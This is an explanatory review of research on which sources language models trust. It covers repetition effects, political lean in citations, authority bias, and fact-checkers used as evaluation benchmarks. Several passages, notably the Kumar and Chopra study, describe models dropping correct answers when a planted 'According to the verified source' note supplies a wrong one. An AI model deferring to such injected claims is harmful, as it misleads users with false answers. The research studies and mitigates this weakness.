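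Schuster and colleagues then added a third option, "Can't be answered", which is arguably the correct choice when two unsourced tables conflict. Seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 4%, with or without source names. The larger Qwen models and the largest Llama used it much more, between about 30% and 59% of the time. Similarly, in one task from *The SMeL Test* (2025), a model receives a single untrustworthy document that contains an answer, and it passes only if it declines to copy that answer.

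Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor substitute for observing which ones it follows. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, then compared the answers with the models' behavior. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction but stronger. In 38 others, it was in the opposite direction. The models also agreed with each other more in their stated preferences than in their behavior. An auditor who relied on asking models would therefore find a clearer ranking of sources than the one that affects their answers.

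### When the less trusted source repeats itself

A search often returns the same claim several times, because websites copy one another. To test how this repetition affects the ranking, Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media accounts in three ways. They used the source preference when each side appeared once as a baseline, and measured how far the preference moved from it.

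| What the model saw against one government table | Average change (points) | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own identical table | 33.9 | Social media |
| Two accounts named together on one table | 6.2 | Government |
| One account, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 | Social media |

The models responded mostly to repeated text, not to the number of accounts. Showing one account's table twice, which adds no evidence, had nearly as much effect as showing two accounts with a table each. Naming both accounts on one table had only a fifth of that effect, though it should have worked about as well as separate tables if the models were counting accounts. Psychologists have found something similar in people, who rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

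Most models favoured an unsourced table shown twice over a sourced table shown once, though source names still had some influence. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source. A retrieval system that fetches five copies of one rumour and a single agency page could therefore produce the wrong answer, even if the model usually favours agencies.

Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore mere repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers tried it on Gemma-3-4B, keeping one frozen copy as a "teacher" and training a second copy, the "student", to match the teacher's answers. The training minimised

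L = 0.2 · D(t, s) + 0.8 · D(t, s′)

Here t is the teacher's probabilities for A and B when each table appears once, s is the student's on the same prompt, and s′ is the student's when one table appears twice. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The term with s preserves the model's ordinary preferences. The term with s′, which has more weight, penalises the student for changing its answer when a table is repeated.

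This training, combined with a prompt to consider the sources' credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% in contests between a government agency and an unsourced table, from 45.9 points to about 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency (21.5 points, down from 29.6). In contests between a government agency and social media accounts, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1. The training examples contained only newspapers and private individuals, so the improvement extended to kinds of source that were not in them.

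This result is promising, but it comes from one small model. Software could have deleted the duplicate table in the experiment, but real web pages repeat a claim in different words, sometimes with new evidence, and nobody has shown that the training handles those cases. The method also preserves the teacher's preferences, good or bad. Schuster and colleagues say that no single ranking of sources is right in every context, since lobbyists can capture institutions and an individual can know better than an official body.

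### Real outlets and their politics

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of 12 models on real news outlets, academic journals and online shops, which already have reputations. In one set-up, a model saw two news stories with the same meaning under different outlets' names and had to pick the one with higher journalistic standards. Larger models had clear preferences and mostly favoured the same outlets, while the smallest models had weak preferences. Relying on the name is hard to call an error in itself, because a person asked the same question would also look at the names, as nothing else distinguishes the stories.

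The preferences also depended on the subject. When choosing papers for a seminar, models picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its match-ups on health and medical science but only 19% of those on computer vision.

The source's name had more questionable effects when the articles differed. Khan and colleagues collected coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that groups left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same news. A model had to choose one of the three articles and explain its choice. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the labels so that a right-leaning article carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name, the models often chose that article, following the label more than the text.

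The ranking was not explained by how often an outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large collections of training text. Fox News often appeared near the phrase but ranked low, while the BBC and CNN appeared near it less often and ranked high. The cause of the preferences remains unknown.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, looked at citations specifically. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events of 2024, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article that could answer it, and asked for a reply with citations. For a question about Donald Trump's position on abortion, for instance, the articles came from *Vox* and *National Review*. Human raters checked a sample of 50 pairs and judged the two articles equally relevant in 94% of them. The researchers then computed a citation preference index:

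CPI = 100 × (L − R) / (L + R)

L and R are the numbers of citations to left- and right-leaning articles. GPT-4o scored 9.15, which means about 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones. The other models ranged from 4.97 to 10.64.

Removing the outlets' names substantially reduced the models' preference for left-leaning articles, though a slight one remained. Swapping the names largely reversed the preference. The models were also far better at identifying an outlet's political side from its name than an article's side from its text. GPT-4o was 99.8% accurate with names but only 63.6% accurate with text, where guessing would give about 50%. Six standard document-ranking programs, which mostly match the text of a question to the text of a page, showed little lean either way.

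Critics can fairly say that models in these tests treat the same article differently depending on its publisher's politics. But an outlet's name also signals a reputation for accuracy, and the models may be responding to that. The swaps change both at once, so researchers would need to compare left- and right-leaning outlets with equal reliability ratings to separate the two effects. Both studies are also weakened by taking their political labels from AllSides, which reflects American views and mostly rates outlets, not individual articles.

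In Yang's counts, OpenAI's models cited left-leaning news outlets dozens of times as often as right-leaning ones. A 55 to 45 split between two articles already in the prompt is far too small to produce that gap. Yang classified outlets differently from Dai and colleagues and tested different models, but much of the gap in deployed assistants probably arises before the model chooses between sources, from the questions people ask and the pages a search returns.

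### Instructions that fail and instructions that work

Telling the model to be neutral did not reliably remove these preferences. Khan and colleagues added an instruction not to favour any news source, which had little effect and in some cases increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Dai and colleagues tried a general request for unbiased citations and a more elaborate prompt that had the model analyse each article's possible bias before answering. With nearly every combination of model and prompt, the citations became more left-leaning. One possible explanation is that the word "unbiased" leads a model to choose outlets with a reputation for neutrality, but neither team tested this.

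More specific instructions can work. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4.1-Nano choose between Amazon sellers and told it to put price first, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Telling a model to be unbiased is less specific, because the model has to decide what bias is. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an automated search for better prompt wording reduced the effect of outlets' names on related tasks, such as judging an article's political slant. So the failures may be due more to hand-written appeals to neutrality than to prompting in general.

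### Newer models and facts they already know

The experiment with fictional tables leaves much unanswered because its models date from 2024 and early 2025, answered with a single letter and no reasoning, and had no prior information about the subject. An assistant usually has some prior information, so the more practical question is whether a source's name can make it abandon a correct answer.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) used trivia questions with free-form answers. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and added the note "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. Grok-4.20 changed 87.5% of its correct answers to the wrong one, and GPT-5.4 changed 44.7%. Five open-weight models changed between 44.9% and 82.9%. Gemini-3.1-Pro changed only 0.6%, and the researchers have no explanation for this. They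 also varied the note's wording for the open-weight models. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers, and a "verified" source changed the most.

The same wrong answer had much less effect on most models when a user proposed it. When the user claimed to be a domain expert, Grok's rate of wrong answers rose by 0.8 points and GPT-5.4's fell by 3.1, whereas they rose by 79.6 and 34.5 points when the verified source gave the wrong answer to the same questions. Developers have trained models not to agree with whatever users say, but this training evidently doesn't protect them against a misleading source.

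Kumar and Chopra looked for the reason inside the open-weight models. As a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these numbers over many prompts with a source's endorsement and many without, and took the difference as a direction, v. They could then remove that direction from the model's internal state h while it worked:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

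In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction cut agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 points and agreement with a wrong user by 16.8. Removing a direction built from users' endorsements cut agreement by 10.8 points for sources and 41.6 for users. Deference to sources and deference to users are therefore partly separate in this model, and two other open-weight models showed a similar pattern. The researchers did not test whether a model altered in this way still accepts corrections from a source that is right.

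"Verified source" is an odd kind of authority, because it names no institution and anyone can write it on a web page. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used the names of 132 real news sites instead and got a very different result. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a particular site gave a certain figure, between a third of the true value and three times it. Over nearly 670,000 trials, they correlated how much the models changed their answers with the site's reliability, taken from a composite of several rating systems. A correlation of 1 would mean that models always moved further for more reliable sites. The correlation was about 0.03 overall, and no model exceeded 0.06. The correlation with a site's popularity was also tiny, at about 0.07.

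Newer and larger models in this test were better at judging whether a claim was plausible. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when a site contradicted it, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But newer and larger models were no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. The models had some knowledge of which sites were reliable but made little use of it, even when prompted. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site before reconsidering, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the composite, but the link between reliability and change of mind rose only to 0.09.

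These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the experiments tested different things. Schuster and colleagues compared broad kinds of source, such as a government office and an anonymous account. Khan and colleagues put two outlets side by side and asked about quality, while Ashkinaze and colleagues showed one news site at a time and asked about a number. A model may react strongly to a broad label like "government" or "verified", and to a famous name when it has to choose, yet barely distinguish a careful newspaper from a careless one when it sees only one of them, as an assistant does when it reads a single retrieved page.

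### Fact-checkers, scientists and the World Health Organization

Few experiments name the authorities that people argue about most, but Khan and colleagues included the Associated Press's fact-checking service among their news sources. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred it in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. The model seems not to have connected the handle with the organisation. The reverse mistake is more worrying, since a model might trust an impostor with a convincing name as if it were the real fact-checker.

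*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) used the World Health Organization (WHO) as its most authoritative source. On clearly false claims, all four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, moved further towards the claim when the named source was more authoritative. With the WHO as the source, they moved one to two points on the study's scale. On claims worded in absolute terms, a more authoritative source made the models more resistant, so the effect of naming the WHO depends on the kind of claim.

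The same gradient appears with individual experts. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found it for scientific, legal and medical questions. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, attributed wrong hints on medical questions to people of differing expertise. Three small models followed the hints more readily as the stated expertise rose, and the internal trace of the correct answer faded late in processing. Step-by-step reasoning only partly restored it.

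Models do not always find scientists more credible than other sources. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, attributed meaningless but profound-sounding statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader, and asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how credible they were. People in an earlier study of 24 countries had rated the scientist 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the models usually rated the spiritual leader higher. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the models mostly switched to favouring the scientist, mainly because the spiritual leader's rating fell. The study used only two statements of each kind, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but does not establish how common it is.

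In another of Guan's tests, one villager got 18 of 20 river-level forecasts right and another got 10 of 20. GPT-5 rated natural explanations of village events, such as a fever caused by conditions in the goat pens, 20.2 points more likely on a 100-point scale when the better forecaster endorsed them. For explanations involving spirits, the difference was 3.5 points. The better forecaster's advantage depended on the subject, as did the medical journal's, which disappeared on computer vision.

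Nearly all of this work is in English. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) is an exception. Its sentences report the same kind of news from either an official text message or a neighbour. Turkish suits this test because its verb endings can mark whether a speaker witnessed something or only heard about it, so a model's trust in a source may show in the verb endings it uses.

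Schuster, Khan, Dai and Ashkinaze and their colleagues did not test Wikipedia as a source, although it is among the sites that assistants cite most. The experiments also did not include live searching. Kumar and Chopra put the misleading note directly into the prompt, and Guan ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. An assistant that reasons at length and runs its own searches could look for a second source when an authority contradicts the answer it would otherwise give, but it could also find only pages that repeat the first source.

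## Fact-checkers as the measure of truth

Assistants cite fact-checkers, and researchers use fact-checkers' verdicts to grade assistants' answers. When a paper reports that a model judged 90% of political claims correctly, it often means the model gave the same rating as PolitiFact 90% of the time. Many audits of citations rely on similar judgements, because they take their lists of credible websites from companies that employ journalists to rate sites. If these organisations favour one political side, a model can score higher by favouring it too.

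### The case against fact-checkers

Most of the critics are American conservatives. Their strongest argument is that a mostly liberal profession decides whose statements to examine, how to word each claim and which experts to call, and then publishes the result as fact. Social media platforms and AI developers act on the verdicts as though nobody had made those choices. The argument combines three charges, each of which needs different evidence.

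One criticism of fact-checkers concerns how they choose which claims to check. Eric Ostermeier of the University of Minnesota counted PolitiFact's ratings of politicians from January 2010 to January 2011. PolitiFact had checked the parties about equally, with 191 statements by Republicans and 179 by Democrats. It rated 74 of the Republican statements (39%) and 22 of the Democratic ones (12%) False or Pants on Fire. These counts could mean that Republicans said more false things that year or that PolitiFact picked more of their false statements. PolitiFact replies that it chooses claims for their news value and never set out to measure honesty, although its website has long shown a tally of ratings for each politician.

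Critics also say that the verdicts are biased. In September 2020, PolitiFact gave its Pants on Fire rating to a virologist's claim that the coronavirus was man-made in a laboratory. It withdrew the rating in May 2021, explaining that its sources had included researchers who said nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that other scientists now disputed this. A fact-checker can thus pass on the overconfidence of the experts it consults. But showing bias would require counting the errors against each side, and the two sides disagree about which verdicts are wrong.

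The remaining charge is that fact-checkers rate opinions and predictions as if they were facts. Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler made this argument in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013). Barack Obama's promise that Americans who liked their health plan could keep it is a good example. PolitiFact rated it True in 2008, when the law did not yet exist and there was nothing to check. It rated a later version Half True, then named the promise Lie of the Year in 2013, after insurers had cancelled millions of policies. Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that Uscinski and Butler had generalised from selected examples, and that leading fact-checkers mostly agreed with one another when they examined the same campaign advertisements.

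### Meta's decision

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began paying outside organisations to check posts in 2016, among them PolitiFact, Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP). On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would end the programme in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed "more trust than they've created", as Zahn reported in *Here's why Meta ended fact-checking, according to experts* (2025). According to Tweakers' *Meta gaat stoppen met factchecken en stapt over naar communitynotes*, Meta saw bias in what some fact-checkers chose to check and how they checked it. Meta also said that they had checked too much, and that its own system had then added intrusive labels to the posts and reduced their reach, so that a programme meant to inform people often censored them.

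Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, answered that fact-checkers had never censored or removed posts and only added information, according to The Conversation's *Meta is abandoning fact checking* (2025). Her account and the complaint about censorship can both be right, because the fact-checkers wrote the articles and Meta decided to demote the posts. The complaint was therefore largely about Meta's own rules. Meta gave no figures on bias. Stray and Sneider (2025) accept in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics* that the decision was political but argue that the programme never achieved trust or scale.

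Meta adopted Community Notes, a system X developed, in place of fact-checkers. Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, other users rate the notes, and the platform displays those that people with differing views find helpful. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries and said it hoped they would become the new standard on its platforms, according to AFP's *Meta teste les notes des internautes en Amérique latine* (2026). Days later Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, asked it not to replace fact-checking with notes (Geo News, *Oversight Board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Outside the United States, Meta still pays dozens of organisations for fact-checks, including AFP, which therefore has a financial interest in the story it reported.

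Meta says that in the US it now labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under its old fact-checking programme. But the notes seem to cover different posts. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked up posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, and found notes on 3.0% of those on Instagram and 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that its programme is newer. Mantzarlis once ran the International Fact-Checking Network, and in this comparison he treats AFP's choice of posts as the right one, which is the point in dispute.

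### The US government and the rating companies

NewsGuard, a company founded by the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, scores news sites from 0 to 100. It uses nine criteria and sells the scores to AI developers and advertisers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute*. Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in late 2024 that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media and that it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. NewsGuard replied that its criteria are public and apolitical, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low scores.

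U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* traces the dispute from May 2025, when the FTC demanded nearly all of NewsGuard's records since 2018, including the identities of its employees. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, accusing the agency of retaliating against protected speech. NewsGuard's lawyers come from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group that calls the ratings "quintessential journalistic activity" (FIRE, 2026). The FTC rejected the retaliation claim in its own ruling on the demand.

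The government's legal case is about competition between advertising agencies. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued Dentsu, WPP's media arm and Publicis. Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites* reports that they accused the agencies of adopting a common standard for which sites to avoid, based partly on NewsGuard's ratings, instead of competing over such standards. The agencies settled at once and accepted ten-year orders, so no court tested the allegation. The FTC told the judge in NewsGuard's case that the orders bar the agencies from directing advertisers' money based on views about "the veracity of news reporting", unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. A similar condition binds Omnicom, another large agency.

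The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the FTC also withdrew its demands to the Global Disinformation Index and to Media Matters, a left-wing media watchdog. Media Matters had already won a preliminary injunction from a judge who found "retaliatory animus", and Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Settles With Watchdog Journalism Non-Profit Media Matters For America* reports that the two sides have settled. NewsGuard is still fighting the conditions on the agencies, which it says drove away customers. A judge refused it an injunction because it had not shown irreparable harm. Perlman's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* (2026) reports that the appeal judges also asked about harm at the hearing on 6 October 2026. They have not yet ruled.

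Immigration policy has also put pressure on fact-checkers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the State Department had told consulates to screen skilled-worker visa applicants for past work in fact-checking or content moderation, and to refuse those it considered complicit in censorship. None of these measures requires showing that a particular rating or fact-check was wrong.

### How often fact-checkers agree

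Snopes and PolitiFact rarely contradict each other when they check the same claim, though they should do so often if verdicts reflected the politics of whoever wrote them. For a 2023 study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Sian Lee and colleagues collected 22,349 articles by the two organisations and found 749 claims that both had checked. About 30% of the pairs had different labels, mostly because the organisations use different scales or had focused on different parts of a claim. After the researchers adjusted for minor differences in ratings, only one pair conflicted.

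Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that both had checked only about one in ten statements. They agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those rated Half True or Mostly False. Many of politicians' most disputed claims fall in that middle range because they use a correct number to imply something false.

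Fact-checkers agree even less when somebody else picks the claims. For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts that X users had asked chatbots about. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, according to the latest figures, cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026). The near-perfect agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact was on claims that both had chosen to write about, many of them rumours with a clear answer.

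Even perfect agreement on verdicts would not show that fact-checkers select statements fairly. Suppose that politicians of each party make 1,000 checkable statements and that 200 of each party's are false. A fact-checker examines 100 from each party. Because of what its editors find suspicious, 60 of the Republican statements it picks are false, compared with 30 of the Democratic ones. It judges every statement correctly, and a rival that re-examines the same 200 statements agrees every time. The published record still makes Republicans look twice as dishonest as Democrats, although the two parties make false statements at the same rate. To detect this, researchers would need to judge a random sample of everything politicians say, including the many statements that no editor would find interesting.

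True and Mostly True verdicts make up only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's, as Wack and Warren note from the study by Lee and colleagues. These shares are low because fact-checkers look for doubtful claims, and this selection need not favour either party. But it means that a fact-checker's archive contains little on true statements that people wrongly doubt.

### Balanced panels and Community Notes

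*Scaling Up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds* (2021), by Jennifer Allen and colleagues, compared professional fact-checkers with ordinary Americans on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professionals researched each article, while 1,128 ordinary Americans read only headlines and opening sentences. The average rating of a small panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the professionals' average about as well as the professionals matched each other. That agreement is hard to explain if liberal bias drives the fact-checkers' verdicts. However, individual Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than individual Republicans did, so the choice of panel matters.

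Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues applied the same idea to whole websites in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Those who had used a pro-Trump hashtag were later suspended 4.4 times as often as those who had used a pro-Biden one, but they had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This remained true when politically balanced panels of laypeople rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did. A gap in suspension rates can therefore come from differences in behaviour rather than political bias. The result doesn't prove that every suspension was fair, and laypeople may trust a site mainly because they have heard of it.

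Community Notes turns a similar principle into software. X predicts how each user will rate each note with the formula

r = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) · f(note)

Here μ is the average rating and i(user) is how generously the user tends to rate. The two f terms place users and notes on a scale that the software infers from who agrees with whom. This scale largely tracks political division. i(note) is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for shared politics, and X displays a note only if this is high enough (about 0.4 in its published rules). A note that only one side likes gets a large f and a small i(note).

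Renault, Mosleh and Rand used these notes in a separate 2025 paper and found that, of the posts users had flagged as misleading, 2.3 times as many were by Republicans as by Democrats. The raters came from across the political spectrum, so the objection that the judges were biased is less convincing here than with PolitiFact. Selection remains a problem, because volunteers choose which posts get a note. Like professional fact-checks, the notes are also tilted towards false claims. Contributors can write that a post is "not misleading", but X's rules never allow such a note to appear beneath the post. Wack and Warren found 2,981 of these "not misleading" notes on the posts they studied.

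Notes also depend partly on fact-checkers. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Nadav Borenstein and colleagues found that at least 5% of English-language notes link to a professional fact-check, several times the share reported in earlier work. Notes on posts tied to wider misinformation narratives were about twice as likely to do so. Phil Chetwynd, AFP's news director, argues that notes work only when contributors can draw on fact-checkers' journalism. Still, about 95% of notes cite something else or nothing, so most could exist without a fact-checker, although some of the news stories they cite will have used one.

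### Models marked against PolitiFact

The largest published comparison of models with a fact-checker is by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. They gave each model the claim and the name of whoever had made it, and asked it to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or "Not Enough Information".

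The score, called macro F1, starts with two numbers for each rating. Precision, P, is the share of the model's Half True answers, for instance, that PolitiFact also rated Half True. Recall, R, is the share of PolitiFact's Half True claims that the model labelled that way. The two combine as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the plain average over the six ratings. It stops a model from doing well by calling nearly everything False. A perfect match scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.16.

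The standard models, answering from memory, scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, so some did no better than guessing. Models trained to reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Google's models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page.

Curated evidence had the largest effect. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise PolitiFact's articles and stored about 24,000 summaries in a database. For each claim, software retrieved the three, six or nine most similar summaries and added them to the prompt, which raised the score by 233% on average. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a best score of 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries.

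But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The matching article was among the top three results for 96% of claims, so the model usually needed only to recognise the answer and copy it. No condition supplied the evidence without the verdict, so the experiment can't support DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that models are limited more by access to the right information than by how they reason over it. It does show that an assistant can reliably follow a fact-check once it has found the right one, which is useful for old rumours but much less so for a claim made this morning. The search results have a similar weakness, because 44% to 59% of the answers from OpenAI's search models linked to the article that supplied the correct label.

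Quelle and Bovet (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*. They drew 500 claims for each of PolitiFact's six ratings and let the models search Google, but removed every result from PolitiFact. Search helped the models tell broadly true claims from broadly false ones, but on the six-point scale, accuracy ranged from 0% to 86% depending on the rating. Other fact-checkers' articles could still appear in the results, so the test did not fully isolate the models' own judgement.

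All these models are old, and a current one would probably score higher from memory. The six-point scale is also a strange target, because Lim's results suggest that a skilled journalist at *The Washington Post* would lose many points against PolitiFact on Half True and Mostly False without being worse at the job. Comparing a model with a second professional is therefore most informative. On the 188 posts from X, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. An earlier version of the paper gave 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

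### Why agreement is a poor measure of accuracy

Suppose a fact-checker is right on 90 of 100 claims, each of which is simply true or false. One model accepts the 90 correct verdicts and rejects the 10 wrong ones. Another model copies the 10 wrong verdicts and makes 10 mistakes of its own elsewhere. Both agree with the fact-checker 90% of the time, but the first is right on all 100 claims and the second on 80. In general, if a is the rate of agreement and c is the fact-checker's own accuracy, the model's accuracy lies between

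|a + c − 1| and 1 − |a − c|

As agreement approaches 100%, both limits on the model's accuracy approach c, the fact-checker's own accuracy. A model trained to match PolitiFact will at best be as accurate as PolitiFact, and it will get a perfect score on the test even though its mistakes share any political lean in PolitiFact's. This hardly matters if c is high and the errors don't favor one side, but critics dispute both assumptions, so a high score can't answer their criticism.

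Ratings of websites create a similar problem. DeVerna and colleagues used NewsGuard's ratings to score the pages that OpenAI's search models cited, and nearly 99% counted as generally credible. The most cited site was PolitiFact, which has NewsGuard's top score of 100. In that case, journalists at one organisation had judged journalists at another by standards common to the profession. For readers who accept those standards, the 99% figure shows that the models rarely cite unreliable sites, but it is of little use to readers who doubt them. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with a list that pools several sets of ratings. Yang and Ashkinaze and colleagues also used composite ratings in the work described earlier. Pooling removes the quirks of a single rater but keeps whatever assumptions the raters share.

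DeVerna and colleagues also report a strong liberal bias in the citations, using the same Twitter-based measure as Yang. PolitiFact scores about −0.3 on that scale, which would be just inside the centre by Yang's cut-offs. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) used labels from AllSides and similar services and found a leftward lean in older, smaller models. As in the experiments with outlets' names, a preference for accurate sites could look like a preference for left-leaning ones.

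Researchers could replace fact-checkers' ratings with those of balanced lay panels, which neither side can dismiss as a group. They could also use claims that events or records later settled, such as a forecast of unemployment or a statement about how a senator voted. A test using such claims would be fairer but cover a narrower range, because they are easier to judge than most of what people argue about.

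### People who ask a chatbot to check

Chatbots already check far more claims than fact-checkers do. On X, users can reply to a post with a question for Grok, xAI's assistant, and get a public answer within seconds. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.6 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok, and Democrats to ask Perplexity.

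Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests for Grok to fact-check posts, made in January and February 2026. Among posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. On a sample of these posts, Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. About half of what people doubt may therefore be accurate, and professional fact-checkers publish little that would reassure them. However, the estimate depends on two chatbots, which may make the same mistakes. Grok's reasoning was also hard for users to check, because only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others mentioned unnamed reports or searches.

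Community Notes reached few of the same posts. Only 3.3% of those in Wack and Warren's final sample displayed a note. In *Asking Grok* (2026), Bobek and colleagues found that 4.9% of 69,157 posts that users had raised with Grok for any reason had received a note, displayed or not. So most doubted posts had an answer from Grok but no note. This is worrying when news moves fast. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok contradicted itself about an AI-generated video of a bombed airport, sometimes within minutes.

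In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested the effect of giving fact-checking chatbots a political leaning. They built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with web search. They instructed one to express left-leaning principles and had it search left-leaning outlets, and they set up the other the same way for the right. Both had to cite a fact-checker such as Snopes where possible. The 705 American participants rated their trust in each of eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed the headline with a chatbot, and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used each chatbot for four headlines, and in the second, 293 people chose one chatbot.

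| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the chatbot gave a wrong verdict on a true headline, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. The chatbot's perceived politics had surprisingly little effect. In the first study, people gained less trust in a true headline when both the headline and the chatbot were politically distant from them, but the chatbot's perceived politics made no difference for false headlines. An "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered trust in a headline, even when the headline was true.

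When people could choose a chatbot, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate, labelling 80% to 86% of true headlines correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the other. But the false headlines and some of the true ones came from fact-checkers' websites, and the chatbots were told to consult such sites. The accuracy figures therefore partly measure whether a chatbot found the article that supplied the answer. The study measured trust immediately after each conversation, so it is not known how long the changes lasted.

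A chatbot's brand may affect how people react to its fact-checks more than laboratory findings about its politics suggest. When Renault and colleagues told people which model had written a fact-check, reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines, while reactions to Perplexity's did not. An earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), also gives reason for caution about assistants not set up for fact-checking. The version of ChatGPT it used labelled only 15% of true headlines as true, and did not improve people's overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

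### Fact-checking under rival national systems

The American argument is about whether private fact-checkers favour one party. Asmolov's commentary *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026) considers what happens when governments run the fact-checkers and shape the AI models. Russia sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name closely resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network, and a project called War on Fakes, which endorses claims that match the official account of the war in Ukraine. The head of the state news agency TASS has said that the Russian network uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this as a statement of intent because nobody has confirmed what the system does.

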